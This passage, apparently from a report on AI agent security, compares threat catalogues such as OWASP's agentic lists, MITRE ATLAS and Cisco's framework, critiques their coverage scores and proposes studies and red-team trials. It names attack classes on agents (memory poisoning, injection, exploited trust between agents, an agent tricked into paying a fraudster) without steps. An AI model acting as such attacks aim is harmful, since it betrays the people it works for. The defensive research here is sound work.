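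A comparison published in March 2026 tested coverage by starting from possible threats instead of past incidents. Its researchers used generative AI and validation by domain experts to compile a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in nine categories. They then scored 16 security frameworks on each threat, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific countermeasure.

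The four frameworks below include the three with the highest coverage. The means and some of the counts follow from the published percentages.

| Framework | Threats scoring 2 or 3 | Threats scoring 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic guidance | 126 (65.3%) | 28 (14.5%) | 1.80 |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 120 (62.2%) | 9 (4.7%) | 1.67 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model and set of defences for agents | 120 (62.2%) | 6 (3.1%) | 1.65 |
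| MITRE ATLAS | 102 (52.8%) | 19 (9.8%) | 1.63 |

The headline coverage figure is the share of threats that score 2 or 3. OWASP's 65.3% therefore means that its guidance is at least indirectly relevant to 126 threats, but it offers a specific countermeasure for only 28. If only specific countermeasures counted, ATLAS would rise to second place.

A scale that starts at 1 can make weak coverage look better than it is. A framework with nothing useful on any threat would have a mean of 1, which is 33% of the maximum. The headline figure avoids this problem because a score of 1 counts as uncovered, but the averages for each category don't. To correct for it, a reader can measure how far each average is from the bottom of the scale to the top:

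corrected coverage = (mean score − 1) ÷ 2

Across all 16 frameworks, the worst-covered category was non-determinism, where agents act differently on the same input. Its mean score of 1.23 is 41% of the maximum, but its corrected coverage is only 12%. Data leakage was the next worst, with a mean of 1.34 (17% corrected). Even the best-covered category, memory poisoning, averaged 1.58 (29% corrected). These averages include general government documents that were not written with agents in mind, one of which covered 6.2% of the threats.

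The conclusion in the comparison's summary that no framework covers a majority of any category doesn't fit the comparison's own scores. OWASP averaged 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance, a total of 41 points, so at least 11 of the 19 must have scored 2 or 3. The conclusion can be true only if "coverage" has a stricter meaning in the summary than in the ranking.

The list of threats is a bigger problem because it may be unbalanced. The researchers describe the threats as plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed weaknesses in any product. Generative AI can easily produce many variants of one threat, and an expert can confirm that each is plausible without checking the balance of the whole list. Non-determinism, data leakage and the exploitation of trust between agents have 34 threats each, together more than half of the list, while injection has only seven. If the researchers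 had also divided injection into 34 threats, every framework's total could have changed even though its advice stayed the same.

The OWASP result also combines five documents, including the Top 10, the longer threat list and guidance on governance, so the Top 10 alone would probably score lower. Microsoft's taxonomy was not among the 16 frameworks, so the comparison can't show whether it covers more or less than OWASP's guidance.

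### The choice of yardstick

The same catalogue can look thorough or patchy depending on the list used to judge it. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, presents software that screens the messages going into and out of an agent. Its designers sorted the threats it looks for into 185 variants and compared them with three OWASP lists:

| OWASP list | Entries covered |
|---|---|
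| LLM Top 10 (2025 edition) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Threat list, T1 to T17 | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Agentic Top 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The software examines one message at a time, so its designers deliberately left out threats that it could detect only by following a longer exchange or monitoring the whole system, such as cascading failures. For example, it would not connect the two sessions of the supplier fraud. The low score against the threat list therefore reflects the product's limited scope. The high score against the LLM list is weak evidence of quality, because the designers drew on all three OWASP lists to build their taxonomy.

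Eticas compared its taxonomy with 18 laws, standards and research taxonomies. Its agentic AI category had a close match in five, a weaker match in two and none in the other eleven, while its bias and fairness category had a close match in twelve. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, since lawmakers and standards bodies finished the binding rules before or just as companies began to use agents widely.

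For the company with the accounts-payable agent, an audit against the EU's AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, would therefore leave many agent risks unexamined. Galdon Clavell and colleagues recommend adding OWASP's list, AIUC-1 or the Cloud Security Alliance's profile for agents. The count of eleven overstates the problem, though, because some of those frameworks have a narrower purpose, such as data privacy, and don't need to cover tool misuse. But some of the five frameworks counted as covering agents may do so only thinly, because a single close match was enough to qualify.

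This kind of comparison also can't show what is missing from the taxonomy that supplies the categories. Eticas therefore ran a second check in the opposite direction, starting from NIST's list of 12 generative AI risks. The Eticas taxonomy covered seven directly and four partly, and had no entry for the twelfth, intellectual property. A company can check its own risk register in the same way, by looking for a row that deals with each entry in an outside catalogue.

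### Are the OWASP lists too narrow?

Chang and colleagues, who wrote Cisco's rival framework, argue that ten risks are too few for either of OWASP's top-ten lists to give a full view of the threats. They say the lists also cover little of an AI system's life cycle and little harmful content, lack detail about how attacks appear in practice, and are hard to turn into controls. They accept that the lists turn scattered research into categories that teams can understand and test.

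OWASP offers the Agentic Top 10 as a starting point. This answers the first complaint if readers go on to OWASP's longer guides, but a busy team may read only the short list.

The complaint about controls is stronger. A designer still has to turn general advice, such as validating content before the agent stores it, into a rule for a particular banking tool. A general list probably can't supply that rule, and Cisco's framework didn't when it was first released. Chang and colleagues write that this first release does not yet fully connect attackers' objectives to controls.

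Cisco's comparison of frameworks also favours its own. It rates each framework on seven dimensions, several taken directly from the design principles of Cisco's framework. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven, and no other gets more than one "Yes". ATLAS gets "No" for multiple agents and tools, although three months earlier MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents through their tools. The criticisms of OWASP may still be fair, but a buyer shouldn't treat the table as an independent assessment.

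### Do different people choose the same entry?

The incident registry can't be used to measure how consistently different people apply the Agentic Top 10 categories. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues don't report an agreement rate. Other projects have measured agreement using their own categories, which gives some idea of what to expect.

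Simple percentages can mislead, because two people will sometimes agree by chance. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) compared an AI model's labels with the researchers' labels for 72 incidents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, had two coders classify attacks independently before discussing their differences.

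| Source | What the labels describe | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | Whether there was an attacker | 66 of 72 (92%) | 0.68 |
| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | The root cause | 55 of 72 (76%) | 0.70 |
| *Agents of Chaos* | The main class of attack | 79% | 0.75 |
| *Agents of Chaos* | The target of the safeguard | 41% | 0.37 |

Agreement was higher on whether there was an attacker than on the root cause, but kappa was slightly lower because it corrects for chance agreement. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement on whether there was an attacker and only 21% on the root cause.

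These results suggest that people can apply a carefully defined set of categories fairly consistently. However, the figures from *Agents of Chaos* cover only attacks that both coders recorded. One coder listed 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 different attacks appeared on both lists. The coders evidently disagreed more about what to record as an attack than about how to classify it. Testers could likewise disagree about whether to report the supplier fraud as one finding or several.

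A useful way to limit such disagreements is to give coders a written rule for choosing one primary label for each incident, as *The CASE Framework* (2026) does. It classifies agent failures by the layer of control that failed. For example, coders choose the first layer if a correctly designed single agent would have prevented the incident, and the third if a person was supposed to oversee the agent but lacked the capacity or authority to act.

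Coders could also add secondary labels, but they rarely agreed on these. The average overlap, measured as the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that either chose, was 0.173. For comparison, two coders who each add two labels and have one in common have an overlap of 0.33. This low agreement matters for users of the Agentic Top 10 because most incidents in the registry have more than one label. Counting only main labels would probably be more reliable than counting all of them.

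People can agree on where an incident belongs and still disagree about which risks matter most. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) found little agreement between the experts' ranking and the incident record, with a kappa of 0.20 and a margin of error that included zero.

None of these projects tested how consistently people apply OWASP's agentic entries, but such a study would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give 100 detailed incident reports to six people working independently, such as two developers, two testers and two auditors. Each person would first mark the separate events in a report and then choose one main entry for each event. The reports should include difficult cases such as the Amazon Q and Replit incidents, which OWASP itself has classified in two ways.

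Half the group could receive an extra instruction to classify each event by its earliest cause. If people given the instruction agreed much more often than the others did, OWASP could add it to its list. With 100 reports, an agreement rate of 75% between two people would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The researchers should also publish the results for each entry so that OWASP can see which definitions confuse people.

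### Does using a catalogue reduce harm?

Even if people agreed on every label, companies might still suffer just as many incidents. We can't tell from public records whether agreement reduces incidents. Kumar and colleagues point out that their registry doesn't include the number of agents in use or comparable systems that had no incidents. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also contain no information on whether any control worked.

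Comparing companies that use a catalogue with those that don't would also be misleading. Careful companies are more likely to adopt one, which would make it look effective even if it did nothing. But a company that follows OWASP's advice on logging will notice more of its incidents, which could make the catalogue look harmful.

To test whether a catalogue helps designers notice problems, researchers could give 60 teams the same description of an accounts-payable agent with ten planted weaknesses, such as bank credentials that never expire. Twenty teams would work from the description alone, twenty would use the catalogue as a checklist, and twenty would draw a data flow diagram before consulting the catalogue. Comparing how many weaknesses each group found would also test the objection that catalogues encourage box-ticking.

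Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it, so the next step would be a randomised trial with companies that are about to build agents. Half would receive the catalogue and training in how to use it, and the other half the same amount of general security advice.

The trial would have to be large if it counted real incidents. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious incident each year and the catalogue halves that rate. The researchers would need about 430 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need far fewer if they had a red team attack every finished agent. If 60% of the agents in one group paid a tester posing as a fraudster, and 40% in the other did, about 95 companies per group would be enough.

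The testers shouldn't know which companies had the catalogue. They should also try some attacks that no entry describes, because a team could prepare well for the ten listed risks and overlook everything else. Finally, the researchers should measure how many genuine invoices each agent pays correctly.
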